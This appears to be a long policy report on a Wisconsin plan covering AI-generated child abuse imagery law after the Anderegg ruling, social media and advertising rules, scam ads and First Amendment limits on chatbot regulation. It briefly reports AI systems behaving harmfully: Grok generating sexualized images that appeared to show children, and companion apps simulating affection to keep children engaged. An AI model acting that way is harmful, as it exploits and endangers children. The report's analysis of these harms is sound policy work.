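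Anderegg's images were allegedly obscene, so *Free Speech Coalition* did not protect them as speech. But they showed no real child, and he kept them at home. The government gave two reasons why *Stanley* should not apply, according to the full opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). It first argued that his computer and software had crossed state lines. The court replied that the charge still punished him for what he had at home, and that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscenity involving adults, but the court found that the decision had depended on where the films were kept, not on their contents.

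The government then argued that virtual CSAM is so dangerous to real children that *Osborne* should apply instead. It gave four reasons, and the court found that the Supreme Court had rejected every one of them in 2002:

- Abusers could use the images to groom children. The Supreme Court had held that the government can't ban speech because it makes a crime more likely at some indefinite time.
- The images could normalize abuse. The Supreme Court had required a much stronger and more direct link between images and abuse.
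- A ban would shrink the market for recordings of real children. The Supreme Court had found this implausible, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer image would sell as well.
- Realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a child is real. The Supreme Court had held that the government can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

The last argument is much stronger now than in 2002, and the judges said they had misgivings. But lower courts must follow the Supreme Court even when technology has changed, and the government had mostly repeated its old arguments, though it could have offered new evidence of a link to abuse. The court looked at some of the research itself and found it inconclusive.

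Lee and Judge Kolar, two of the panel's three judges, also asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a concurrence that Lee wrote. Lee noted that Justices O'Connor and Thomas had foreseen in 2002 that technology might make CSAM laws impossible to enforce. He also raised an argument the government had not made, that demand for AI-generated images might create demand for real ones as training material, because researchers found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators.

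That may be the government's best argument for a future case because, like *Osborne*, it concerns real victims. But the government would need evidence that someone produced CSAM for AI developers, and finding it in a dataset scraped from the internet doesn't show that.

The production, distribution and transfer charges remain. No rehearing request or Supreme Court petition was publicly known by early December. The usual 90 days for a petition ended on November 23, but a justice can extend the deadline by up to 60 days.

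### What the ruling means for Wisconsin charges

Section 948.125 closely resembles the federal provision in Anderegg's case because both cover only obscene images and apply even if the child doesn't exist. A Wisconsin charge for possessing purely virtual images at home is therefore vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. State courts don't have to follow the Seventh Circuit on federal constitutional questions, but they must follow *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition*, and would need a good reason to read those cases differently from the Seventh Circuit.

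The prosecutors in Fond du Lac County argued that the images were never only in the defendant's home, because he had uploaded them to Amazon's servers. Amazon could not have found them otherwise. The Seventh Circuit did not have to consider this argument, because the government had agreed to rely only on possession at home.

The argument has some force, because the Supreme Court has refused to extend *Stanley* to people who import obscene material or transport it across state lines, and uploading a file sends it somewhere. But many phones copy photos to a server automatically, and a court might treat a private online album like a bedroom drawer. If the prosecutors are right, a person could legally keep an image on a memory stick but face a three-year minimum sentence for keeping it on a phone that backs up automatically.

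The ruling also weakens the main practical advantage of the "purported child" definition, which the Legislature wrote so that prosecutors would not have to prove that a child was real. For images kept at home, prosecutors may now have to prove either that the child was real or that the defendant did more than keep the images.

Laws against sharing obscene material are much easier to defend under the Constitution than laws against possessing it at home. The right to keep such material at home does not include a right to sell it, give it away or send it across state lines. The Eighth Circuit applied this distinction to anime images in 2025. It upheld a conviction under the federal provision that covers production and distribution, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images whether the children are real or fictional, according to Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*.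 After the district court's ruling in Anderegg's case, Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn argued that existing laws still gave the government enough options. Pfefferkorn emphasized in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that sending the material to someone else, especially a minor, is a crime.

It is less clear whether the Constitution protects making the images. *Stanley* concerned possession, and Anderegg still faces the production charge, but the Seventh Circuit did not rule on that charge because the government had appealed only the dismissal of the possession charge. Someone who generates an image at home and never shows it to anyone has done little more than possess it there. A defendant facing a five-year minimum for that could reasonably argue that the same protection should apply.

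Crowley's plan would raise the penalties for making and sharing the images, so *Anderegg* does not directly block it. Prosecutors also face less legal risk in cases involving altered images. The Supreme Court did not rule on such images in *Free Speech Coalition*, but it noted that they affect the interests of real children and are closer to the material in *Ferber*.

### How much of this material there is

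Wisconsin's Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force received about 11,000 tips in 2024, up from 7,000 in 2022, according to WisPolitics. The number passed 19,000 in 2025. These totals include every kind of online child exploitation, so we can't tell from them how many tips involve AI. Some of the growth may reflect a 2024 federal law that widened what technology companies must report.

Nationally, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the CyberTipline for such reports, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, Ramirez reported. These figures don't show how many images, victims or offenders were involved. Amazon's single tip in the Fond du Lac case, for example, concerned more than 13,000 files. A report involving generative AI also may not contain a generated image, since it could concern someone who asked a chatbot for one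 and was refused. Companies may miss AI-generated images that look real or wrongly label real ones as AI, so the count could be too low or too high.

British figures are far smaller. The Internet Watch Foundation, a hotline charity, recorded 199 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 426 in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The 2025 figure doesn't cover the whole year, because the department published it in November. The two organizations are evidently counting different things, since Britain's smaller population is not nearly enough to explain the difference between 199 and 67,000.

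The AI tool Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days after a new editing feature appeared on X, including 23,000 that seemed to show children, according to a report quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). "Sexualized" is broader than CSAM, and many of the 23,000 might not meet Wisconsin's definition. All of these sources suggest that the problem is large or growing quickly, but none gives a usable estimate of how many Wisconsin children have been affected.

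### Whether longer sentences would help

Research on crime in general finds that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Someone not deterred by a three-year minimum and a possible 25 years is unlikely to be deterred by a five-year minimum and a possible 40, especially if he doesn't know the penalties. The Fond du Lac defendant seems to have known roughly where the law stood and looked anyway. He reportedly told detectives that he had seen material that was illegal "by this country's standards" and that he would not redistribute or sell it.

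That remark gives some support for punishing distribution more than possession, if people like him consider sharing off limits, but one defendant's account of himself is weak evidence. If the goal is deterrence, extra investigators look like a better use of money. The 2026 bills and another part of Crowley's plan would help fund them.

Longer sentences also keep dangerous people away from children. The benefit depends on how many offenders are dangerous, and the research that the Seventh Circuit cited is mixed. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of federal offenders convicted of possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offense. But in 2012 it had concluded that, in most research, viewing CSAM did not by itself cause people to commit sex offenses. Both findings predate modern image generators, and people who look only at virtual images may differ from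 the offenders studied.

Another argument, this one against making the penalties exactly equal, is that filming the abuse of a child is far worse than generating a picture of a child who doesn't exist. If both acts carry the same sentence, the law gives nobody a reason to choose the lesser one. The Supreme Court made a related point in 2002, suggesting that computer images might drive real ones from the market. Supporters of equal penalties could answer that offenders can use virtual images to groom children, and that the images waste the time of investigators searching for victims.

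An altered image of a real child has a victim, who may have to live with its circulation for years. A bill could reserve the Class C penalty for altered images and for virtual images sent to a child. The harsher penalty would then apply where the harm is clearest, and the law would be easier to defend in court.

### Teenage offenders

Many of the people who make altered images of children are probably children themselves. In The Daily Cardinal's *Creation, distribution of deepfakes penalized under new law* (2025), Jodi Habush Sinykin, a Democratic state senator, described girls telling health care staff about students who huddled over screens and laughed at fake nudes of their classmates. The article also cited a 2023 report by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, in which between 11% and about 20% of students knew of friends or classmates who had used AI to make such images. This is not the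 share of students who make them, because many students can know of the same person.

Currently, a 15-year-old who makes an obscene altered image commits a Class I felony, punishable by up to three and a half years if an adult court sentences him. Fully equal penalties would make it a Class F felony, punishable by up to twelve and a half years. Most 15-year-olds would go through juvenile court and face neither maximum, but Wisconsin prosecutes 17-year-olds as adults.

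The sex offender registry could affect a younger teenager more. Act 224 requires juveniles to register for the virtual CSAM offense unless the court decides after a hearing that they don't have to. A boy who made one picture of a classmate at 14 could still be on the registry after he had completed everything else the court ordered.

High school seniors who have turned 18 face the adult penalties, including the minimum sentence. For recordings of real children, a judge may go below the minimum if the offender is no more than four years older than the child, but Act 224 did not extend that exception to section 948.125. An 18-year-old could therefore get probation for filming a 16-year-old classmate in a sexual act but must go to prison for at least three years for faking an obscene image of her.

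This is almost certainly an oversight, and Crowley's bill would make it worse by raising the minimum to five years. The drafters could fix it by extending the exception to altered images and leaving offenders under 18 in Class I. However, Section 948.125 doesn't cover fake nudes that aren't sexually explicit or obscene, and students who share them for a laugh may lack the intent to harass that Act 34 requires.

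### Banning the tools

Longer prison sentences apply only after someone has made an image. The alternative is to regulate the companies whose tools make such images. In *Felony AI-generated child porn case in Eau Claire County is a test*, a University of Wisconsin-Madison article on a prosecution there, Dietram Scheufele, a professor at the university, asked whether those companies would be liable. Section 948.125 seems a poor way to hold them liable because it requires proof that the defendant knew about the particular material.

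Minnesota enacted a ban on AI "nudification" on May 7, 2026, with 197 legislators in favor and one against. It covers tools that turn a picture of a real adult or child into a sexual image. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can seek damages, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued in late July, calling the law an overbroad ban on speech and on the tools of visual expression. A federal judge twice refused to block the law. In the second ruling, on September 4, the judge found that the public interest favored the state and that xAI had weakened its claim of urgent harm by waiting almost three months to sue. But on October 2, the Eighth Circuit paused enforcement while xAI appeals. The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, so the order is little evidence of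 how the appeal will end.

Wisconsin is in a different circuit and could pass a similar law without waiting. A narrower version, limited to sexual images of identifiable children, would probably be easier to defend because the Supreme Court placed those images closest to real CSAM. It would also help teenagers, because an app that refuses to make a fake sexual image protects both the girl it would depict and the boy who could get a felony record for making it.

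A ban would work best against large companies, which the state can identify and fine. It would be less effective against software that people run on their own computers, as Anderegg allegedly did, because no company sees their requests. Wisconsin would still need its criminal law for those cases.

Companies also need to be able to test their safeguards. In Britain, the ban on creating this material had prevented developers from testing their models for it, so the government proposed letting ministers authorize certain developers and charities to run these tests. Wisconsin's section 948.125 also bans production and has no exception for testing. If the state raises the penalty for production to a minimum of five years, it should add such an exception.

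## The plan's rules for social media and advertising, and who would enforce them

Most of Crowley's plan would regulate "platforms," a word his campaign did not define. The design rules for children are stricter than the laws of South Carolina and Nebraska, two of the three states that the campaign cited as models. They most closely match a Republican bill that passed the Wisconsin Assembly in February 2026. Good evidence shows that platforms profit from scams, but the usual estimate of Wisconsin's losses is rough. The campaign was vaguest about enforcement. It promised parents a right to sue and state agencies more money, but did not name a sum for either.

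### Privacy settings and addictive design

Under Crowley's plan, privacy settings would be strict by default, and only adults could loosen them. Platforms would therefore have to determine which users are adults, and a typed birth date wouldn't establish that.

For adults, the rule would mainly protect against scams such as fake romances by stopping strangers from messaging them. But it would cover only new accounts, and many older people opened their Facebook accounts years ago.

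Crowley would ban infinite scroll for minors, which keeps loading posts so that the user never reaches the end, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap. He would also ban engagement-maximizing feeds, which rank posts by how likely they are to keep the user on the app. A feed that shows posts from a child's friends in chronological order would presumably remain legal.

A company could try to evade a ban on "engagement-maximizing" feeds by saying that its feed maximizes satisfaction. The South Carolina General Assembly's *South Carolina Social Media Regulation Act* (2026) avoids this problem by covering any system that recommends content based on personal data. The act requires these recommendations to be off by default for known minors, except those based on preferences the user has deliberately expressed. Time spent, comments and shares don't count as expressing a preference.

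### How the rules compare with other states' laws

The campaign wrote in its announcement, published by Urban Milwaukee, that states "from South Carolina to Nebraska to California" had implemented "this sort of safety feature." This is only loosely true. South Carolina requires companies to turn off infinite scroll, autoplay, visible like counts and appearance-altering filters by default for users they know are minors, but a 15-year-old can apparently turn them back on unless a parent intervenes.

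The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 504* (2025) also relies on default settings for most features, but it bans notifications to minors outright from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on school-year weekdays. Crowley's notification rule is very similar.

The campaign did not name a California law. The closest match is probably the state's 2024 act on social media addiction, which requires a parent's consent before a company may give a minor a personalized feed or send them notifications at certain hours.

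| | Addictive features for minors | Notifications to minors | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley's plan | Banned | Banned overnight and in school hours | No surveillance ads to anyone |
| South Carolina | Off by default | Off by default overnight and in school hours | No targeted ads to minors |
| Nebraska | Off by default | Banned overnight and in school hours | No targeted ads to minors |
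| California's 2024 act | Personalized feeds need a parent's consent | Need a parent's consent overnight and in school hours | No rule |
| Goeben's bill, as introduced | Banned | Banned at all hours | No profile-based ads to minors |
| Roys's bill | No recommendations based on a minor's data | No rule | No targeted ads to minors |

Nebraska's law also shows a drafting risk. As passed in 2025, it covered only companies that had more than $25 million in revenue, handled the data of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, and made at least half their money from selling or sharing personal data. A company that sells advertising could argue that it doesn't sell data and so is exempt. Nebraska has since expanded the law to cover more companies, according to Thomas's *Nebraska Makes Last Minute Changes to Age Appropriate Online Design Code Act*. South Carolina's law has much the same three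 tests, but a company has to meet only one to be covered.

### The Goeben and Roys bills

In January 2026, Representative Joy Goeben, a Republican, introduced Assembly Bill 963, which applied to social media platforms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. According to BillTrack50, the bill as introduced would have banned infinite scroll, autoplay, profile-based feeds, push notifications and like counts for minors, and required the most private settings by default. Crowley's design rules are therefore closer to Goeben's than to those of the states his campaign cited.

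Crowley's plan and Goeben's bill differ most on parental consent. Goeben's bill required a parent's verifiable consent before anyone under 18 could have an account, and it would have required platforms to estimate the age of most account holders. Crowley's plan would let a 16-year-old open an account without a parent's consent, as long as the account had no addictive features.

The Assembly passed an amended version by 60 to 35 on February 19, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 963* (2026). The Senate held a hearing on March 4 but did not vote, and the bill failed on March 23.

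Senate Bill 758, by the Democratic senator Kelda Roys, had its hearing on the same day and also died without a vote. BillTrack50's *SB758* (2025) lists 19 Democratic sponsors and one Republican. The bill would have barred platforms from collecting data on how minors use them, except what an account needs to work, and from using such data to choose what minors see. It did not restrict infinite scroll or autoplay, although a feed not based on a child's activity would be less able to keep the child scrolling. Roys wanted to regulate companies' practices rather than bar children from social media, according to her office's *Sen. Kelda Roys Testifies to Protect Wisconsinites from Tech Exploitation* (2026).

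Both bills relied on age checks, which drew much of the opposition. NetChoice (2026) objected that Goeben's bill required age estimates for all Wisconsin account holders. In *AB-963/SB-936* (2026), the ACLU of Wisconsin objected that the bill treated a 17-year-old much more like a 7-year-old than like an adult, and that parental oversight isn't safe in every family. The objection about parental oversight has much less force against Crowley's plan, which doesn't require parental consent. Isthmus reported that the ACLU also registered against Roys's bill.

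Another Wisconsin proposal would have avoided both requirements. In *Strong Age Appropriate Design Code Bill Introduced in Wisconsin*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center praised the bill for setting strict privacy defaults without requiring parental consent or making every user prove their age. If Crowley's staff want to start from a Wisconsin text, this bill may be a better model than Goeben's.

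### Surveillance advertising

Crowley's advertising ban is the broadest of the platform rules because it has no age limit. It would allow an ad for running shoes next to an article about marathons, but not one shown to someone because an app had recorded their interest in running.

South Carolina and Nebraska ban targeted advertising only for minors, and only when the ads are based on what someone does across unrelated websites and apps. Instagram can still show a teenager ads based on what she does on Instagram, because both states exempt ads based on activity within a company's own services. Crowley's plan would have to cover those ads too to affect the largest platforms much.

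Roys told Isthmus that she would have loved to ban all advertising to minors on social media but that, judging by the court cases, such a ban would not survive. Crowley's ban is narrower because it would allow ads that don't use personal data, but much wider because it would also cover adults.

### Scam ads

Crowley's proposed identity checks for advertisers borrow from rules that require banks to know who their customers are. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) recommends a version in which platforms check an advertiser's identity, business registration and payment details before approving any ads. This would stop the scammers who put in the least effort. Others would use stolen identities or hijack a real business's account, but their costs would still rise.

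The best evidence for penalties comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reviewed in November 2025. According to the federation's account, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It banned an advertiser only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged some suspected offenders higher prices instead. Meta says the real share of revenue is lower than 10% but has not given a figure.

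Crowley would penalize companies that "knowingly profit from scam ads," and the 95% threshold shows why "knowingly" needs a definition. If Meta's software rates an advertiser 80% likely to be a fraud and Meta charges it extra, the company could say it didn't know the ads were scams. Wisconsin could solve this by defining knowledge of fraud to include a company's own inferences, as South Carolina's and Nebraska's laws on minors do for "actual knowledge" of a user's age.

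Some evidence also supports making platforms respond to scam reports, though the campaign did not say how quickly they would have to. In a 2025 survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 57% of people who reported a scam to a platform saw no action.

### Where the $1.2 billion comes from

The Consumer Federation of America estimated Wisconsin's annual losses by starting with the $169.9 million in Wisconsin losses that people reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024. It divided that figure by 14%, the share of financial fraud victims in a 2017 federal survey who had reported to the police.

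The federation's estimate assumes that victims who don't report lose as much on average as those who do. They may well lose less, since someone who lost a retirement account has more reason to call the FBI than someone who lost $40 on fake concert tickets. If victims who don't report lost half as much on average, Wisconsin's total would be about $690 million. The federation acknowledges the assumption but still calls its estimate a minimum.

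Other estimates of the reporting rate differ. Pew found in April 2025 that 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam had contacted law enforcement, which would imply about $650 million. The head of the FBI's complaint center said in 2018 that it heard from only 10% to 12% of victims, which would imply $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion. The total also includes businesses' losses and crimes such as ransomware that most people wouldn't call scams.

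So $1.2 billion is plausible but very uncertain, and the number that rests on actual complaints is $170 million. The Federal Trade Commission, which collects its own reports, counted $106 million in Wisconsin that year, according to WICPA's *FTC report* (2025). The problem does seem to be growing. In a July update, the Consumer Federation of America put reported losses for 2025 at $194.2 million and estimated losses at $1.38 billion. (The federation is suing Meta over scam ads, so it isn't a neutral source, but anyone can check its arithmetic.)

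Crowley's platform rules would cover only some of the scams that cause these losses. In federal data for 2023, 13% of fraud reports that identified a contact method listed an online ad or pop-up, and 15% listed social media. Phone calls and texts have become the most common way to commit fraud, according to a Better Business Bureau study described in FOX6 News' *Wisconsin Better Business Bureau warns of text, phone scams amid new study*. But among Americans aged 60 and over, social media scams caused $561 million in reported losses in 2024, more than scams that began any other way.

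### Which of these rules could reach chatbots

The notification ban is the most useful rule to apply to chatbots. It is meant to prevent practices such as a companion app messaging a child at midnight to say it misses her. Infinite scroll and autoplay matter less because a chatbot usually responds only after the user types.

The advertising ban could stop a company from choosing ads based on what a user has confided to a chatbot. The scam penalties could also apply to AI companies, because the campaign wrote "tech companies" in that part of the plan instead of "platforms" and included companies that let scammers use their services. The penalties might cover a company whose tool is used to clone a grandson's voice, which is closer to the scam Winklbauer described at the launch than anything the advertising rules cover.

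Neither Wisconsin bill would have done much about chatbots, because Goeben's covered only very large social media companies and Roys's covered only services where private messages between users are a significant feature. Wisconsin could copy South Carolina's definition of an online service, which expressly includes products based on artificial intelligence.

### What a parent would have to prove

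Crowley's plan would let parents sue platforms "when their design choices or recommendations" harm a child. The campaign gave content promoting suicide, eating disorders or drug sales as examples.

Suppose a mother in Green Bay believes that an app's dieting videos gave her 14-year-old daughter an eating disorder. She would have to show that the app is a platform, that it recommended the videos or kept her daughter watching through its design, that her daughter was harmed, and that the design or the recommendations caused the harm. A diagnosis could establish the harm. To prove what the app recommended, she would need a court to order the company to release its records. Causation would be the hardest to prove, because the company would argue that her daughter was already ill and went looking for the videos.

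The campaign did not say whether she would also have to prove that the company was careless or knew of the danger. One possible standard is South Carolina's law, which requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent listed harms, including compulsive use and severe psychological harm, but does not require them to block content that a user deliberately searches for.

Goeben's bill would have made the mother's case much easier, because she could have sued the company for breaking a rule. If the app had autoplay switched on for a child's account, a screen recording might have proved most of her case. For a reckless or knowing violation, she could have recovered the greater of $10,000 or her actual damages, plus attorney fees. A pattern of such violations could also have brought punitive damages. The company would have had a defense if it had used reasonable means and efforts to comply.

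Crowley's plan does not specify damages, attorney fees or defenses, or whether parents could sue a chatbot company. Character.AI is not a platform in the usual sense, and the campaign listed the right to sue separately from the chatbot rules. If "platforms" excludes chatbots, Crowley's plan would give parents fewer rights against AI companies than the Republican chatbot bill from February, which would have let families sue.

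### What the state can already do

The Department of Agriculture, Trade and Consumer Protection (DATCP) enforces the state's false advertising law, and the state Department of Justice can take violators to court after consulting DATCP. The Department of Justice can also sue alongside other states, as it did when Attorney General Josh Kaul joined a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general in suing Meta.

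DATCP has another power that Crowley might use before any bill passes, since the governor appoints its secretary. Under section 100.20 of the Wisconsin Statutes, the department can issue rules against unfair business practices after a public hearing. Breaking such a rule can cost a company up to $10,000 per violation, and a person who loses money because of it can sue for twice the loss plus attorney fees. A rule on scam ads would fit this power better than one on infinite scroll, because a child who can't stop scrolling hasn't lost money. Either rule would probably be challenged in court.

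Both agencies also try to prevent fraud through education. In September 2025, DATCP launched four online toolkits that include crossword puzzles and posters, according to FOX6 News' *Wisconsin woman turns $4,400 crypto scam loss into advocacy*. Auditing how a platform ranks videos or vets advertisers is different work and would require engineers and lawyers.

The state added staff in 2026, but for a different job. On April 8, Governor Evers signed two acts to support the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force. Act 216 provides $400,000 in each year of the 2025–27 budget, and Act 217 adds four full-time positions, according to Madison Commons' *Evers signs bills expanding Wisconsin's Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force*. The positions are for two criminal analysts, a digital evidence examiner and an outreach specialist.

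Representative Jill Billings, who introduced the bills, said the task force had been too short of staff to follow up on every tip. She said it conducts more than 2,500 investigations a year, while tips passed 19,000 in 2025. One investigation can cover several tips, so the shortfall is smaller than these figures suggest, but four people will not close it, and their work will not include checking whether TikTok has turned off autoplay.

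Crowley's campaign promised to fund fraud and antitrust enforcement "aggressively" but gave no figure, and no cost estimate had appeared by early December. Kertscher's post-election list of promises did not include enforcement against technology companies. Crowley's first budget, due in early 2027, should show how much funding he proposes for enforcement.

### The case for and against private suits

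The strongest reason to let families sue is that agencies this small can't take on many large companies. Families also bear the harm and have the most reason to pursue a case. Wisconsin already lets victims of sextortion sue the perpetrators, as UpNorthNews reported, but Billings said that many of the blackmailers are overseas. A judgment against someone in another country, whom the police may never identify, is worth very little, but a platform can be located and has money to pay.

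When only the state can sue under a privacy law, years can pass before anyone enforces it in court. Illinois and Texas both restrict the collection of face scans and fingerprints, but only Illinois lets individuals sue. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois class action, and a judge approved the deal in 2021. Texas has had its law since 2009, but its attorney general didn't file the first case under it until 2022. Texas did get a larger settlement, $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024.

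Illinois also shows how large per-violation damages can become. In 2023, its supreme court ruled that each scan of an employee's fingerprint could count as a separate violation. White Castle, the fast-food chain in the case, estimated that it could owe $17 billion. Legislators limited damages the next year. Goeben's penalty of $10,000 per violation could have caused the same problem. If a court had counted each day of autoplay separately, a company could have owed $3.65 million a year for one child's account. A Wisconsin bill should define what counts as one violation.

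Companies that fear such sums could block too much. A platform worried about suits over eating disorders might stop recommending videos about recovery, or exclude Wisconsin teenagers. South Carolina lets private individuals sue only over dark patterns, meaning designs that manipulate users' choices, according to LexBlog. The attorney general enforces the rest of the law and can seek triple damages, and employees can be personally liable for willful violations. Restricting private suits reduces the risk of many lawsuits, but a parent whose child was harmed by a feed depends on the attorney general to act.

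Critics also say that private suits end in settlements that decide little. The Character.AI cases in January 2026 and the Facebook case in Illinois ended that way, but state suits can too, as Texas's did. Some cases reach a jury. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young user's mental health, and a New Mexico jury found Meta liable in a case brought by the state.

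The California plaintiff relied on ordinary negligence law, which Wisconsin parents can also try to use. A new right to sue would therefore help them most if it made cases cheaper to bring. It could do this by setting minimum damages, covering attorney fees and letting parents sue over a broken rule without proving what caused an illness. The campaign has not promised any of these measures.

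## Limits set by the Constitution and by federal law

The First Amendment is the biggest legal obstacle to Crowley's plan, especially to its rules for companion apps and social media feeds. Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, could block some of the lawsuits he wants to let parents bring. Federal attempts to override state AI laws have made more news but are a smaller threat. Congress has not passed a law that does this, and the leading bills would leave states free to protect children.

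### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

If a court finds that a law restricts protected speech, it must decide how much the state has to prove. Courts generally apply the harder test, strict scrutiny, to content-based laws, which single out speech for its subject or message. The state must then show that it has a compelling interest and that the law restricts no more speech than that interest requires, and most laws fail.

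Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws that restrict speech, and a version of it to laws that restrict advertising. To pass, a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). A law that doesn't restrict speech needs only a rational basis, which almost any child-safety rule has.

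The wording of a Wisconsin bill could therefore determine which test a court applies. A rule that bars a companion app from telling a child it loves her depends on the content of the message, so a judge would probably apply strict scrutiny. A rule that bars the app from sending her any notification at midnight applies regardless of content, so a judge would more likely apply intermediate scrutiny. AB 965, the Wisconsin chatbot bill that failed in March, combined the two approaches. Its definition covered memory, a technical function, and unprompted emotional questions, which a judge can identify only by reading them.

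### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

These tests matter only if a chatbot's output counts as speech, and courts have barely begun to decide that. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed by Sewell Setzer's mother, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred all such claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could review her ruling.

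The free speech group FIRE argues in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, fine-tune a model, write its instructions and filter its replies. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, that the more a company leaves its decisions to AI, the weaker their connection may be to any human being's right to speak.

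Courts will probably protect most chatbot output, if only for the user's sake. A voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure has an interest in the answer whether or not anyone at the company chose the words. But the law is unsettled. Chelle and Ahmad (2026) found in *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* that courts apply traditional doctrines to AI cases, but that these doctrines become less stable when the cases concern speech.

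As of early December, no court was known to have ruled on a state chatbot law. The first ruling may come in a challenge to New York's law. Its vague ban on flattery takes effect on January 1, and the penalties could include shutting down a chatbot, the Associated Press reported, so companies have good reason to sue.

### What a state may keep from children

Even if chatbot output is speech, a ten-year-old may not have a right to all of it. The closest precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that states can protect children but have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. It also rejected the argument that games deserve less protection because they are interactive.

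Wisconsin's evidence would be a problem under *Brown*. California had relied on studies that found a correlation between violent games and aggression, but the Court wanted proof that the games caused harm. The research on companion apps also shows only correlation, and hardly any of it covers children under 13. The Court also doubted that a state may punish companies for giving children protected speech just in case their parents object. A parental consent rule is milder than a ban, but a court could still strike it down.

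Opponents of AB 965 made a similar case. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that tech companies, Chamber of Progress and the conservative Taxpayers Protection Alliance sent legislators a joint letter. They argued that the bill would replace trust in parents to monitor their own children with government rules on speech.

Wisconsin's best reply is that a limit on companion apps regulates the design of a product and protects young children. The state would object to software that remembers a child, contacts her first and simulates affection to keep her coming back, regardless of what the conversations are about. Judge Conway let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia* on roughly this theory, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its replies.

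Crowley's low age limit also helps the plan's constitutional case. California's video game law covered 17-year-olds, who are much better able than ten-year-olds to judge what a chatbot is doing. In *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), the Supreme Court noted that a minor's age is a significant factor in assessing whether the minor is capable of individual choice.

FIRE rejects the distinction between design and speech. It argues that a rule ending a conversation after an hour limits lawful expression, and that switching off memory limits the information a user can get. The argument goes too far when applied to notifications, which a company can delay without changing any conversation. But simulated affection consists of words, and a ban on access would also block everything else the app might produce. A judge who accepted the design argument could still ask why Wisconsin banned the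 product instead of requiring companies to switch off its worst features.

### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

An age limit also affects adults, who may have to prove their age before using a chatbot. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to check ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Six justices applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that a state may keep such material from minors, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do it, and that the burden on adults is incidental.

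The argument depends on minors having no right to the material. Wisconsin could therefore probably require age checks for companion apps that specialize in sexual role-play. But most of what a child hears from a companion, such as "That sounds hard, what happened next?", isn't obscene for anyone. Children presumably have some right to hear it under *Brown*, so an age check would burden protected speech for users of every age. Some courts have applied strict scrutiny to limits on minors' access to online platforms in cases that don't involve obscenity, according to the Congressional Research Service.

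Others read *Paxton* more broadly. The conservative America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* argues that if the government may restrict a physical product, it may restrict its digital counterpart. It is hard to say what the physical counterpart of a companion app would be. Wisconsin licenses therapists and can ban dangerous toys, but a companion app may also resemble a child's imaginary friend, which the state has never regulated.

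Courts may be moving toward the broad reading. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' social media use. Masnick and Gellis then complained in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, that the logic of *Paxton* was spreading beyond pornography. A lawyer defending Crowley's age limit would find that encouraging.

### Feeds and accounts

Courts have disagreed about laws on minors' feeds and accounts, partly because the laws differ. The table gives the latest known status of six of these laws.

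| Law | What it restricts | Position |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2024 act | Personalized feeds for minors without a parent's consent | Ninth Circuit let the feed rule take effect in September 2025; new suits followed in November |
| California's AB 1709 | Addictive feeds and autoplay for under-16s | Google, Meta and TikTok sued on November 4, 2026; no ruling by November 6 |
| Ohio's act | Minors' use of social media | Sixth Circuit sided with the state in June 2026 |
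| Nebraska's Parental Rights in Social Media Act | Minors' accounts, through age checks and parental consent | Judge blocked both requirements in June 2026 |
| Arkansas's Act 900 | "Addictive practices," among other things | Judge blocked it |
| Indiana's Act 1408 | Accounts and personalized feeds for under-16s | NetChoice has sued; start date is January 1, 2027 |

A judge blocked the Nebraska act's age checks and consent rule but let stand its provision for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The act is separate from the design law that Crowley's campaign cited as a model.

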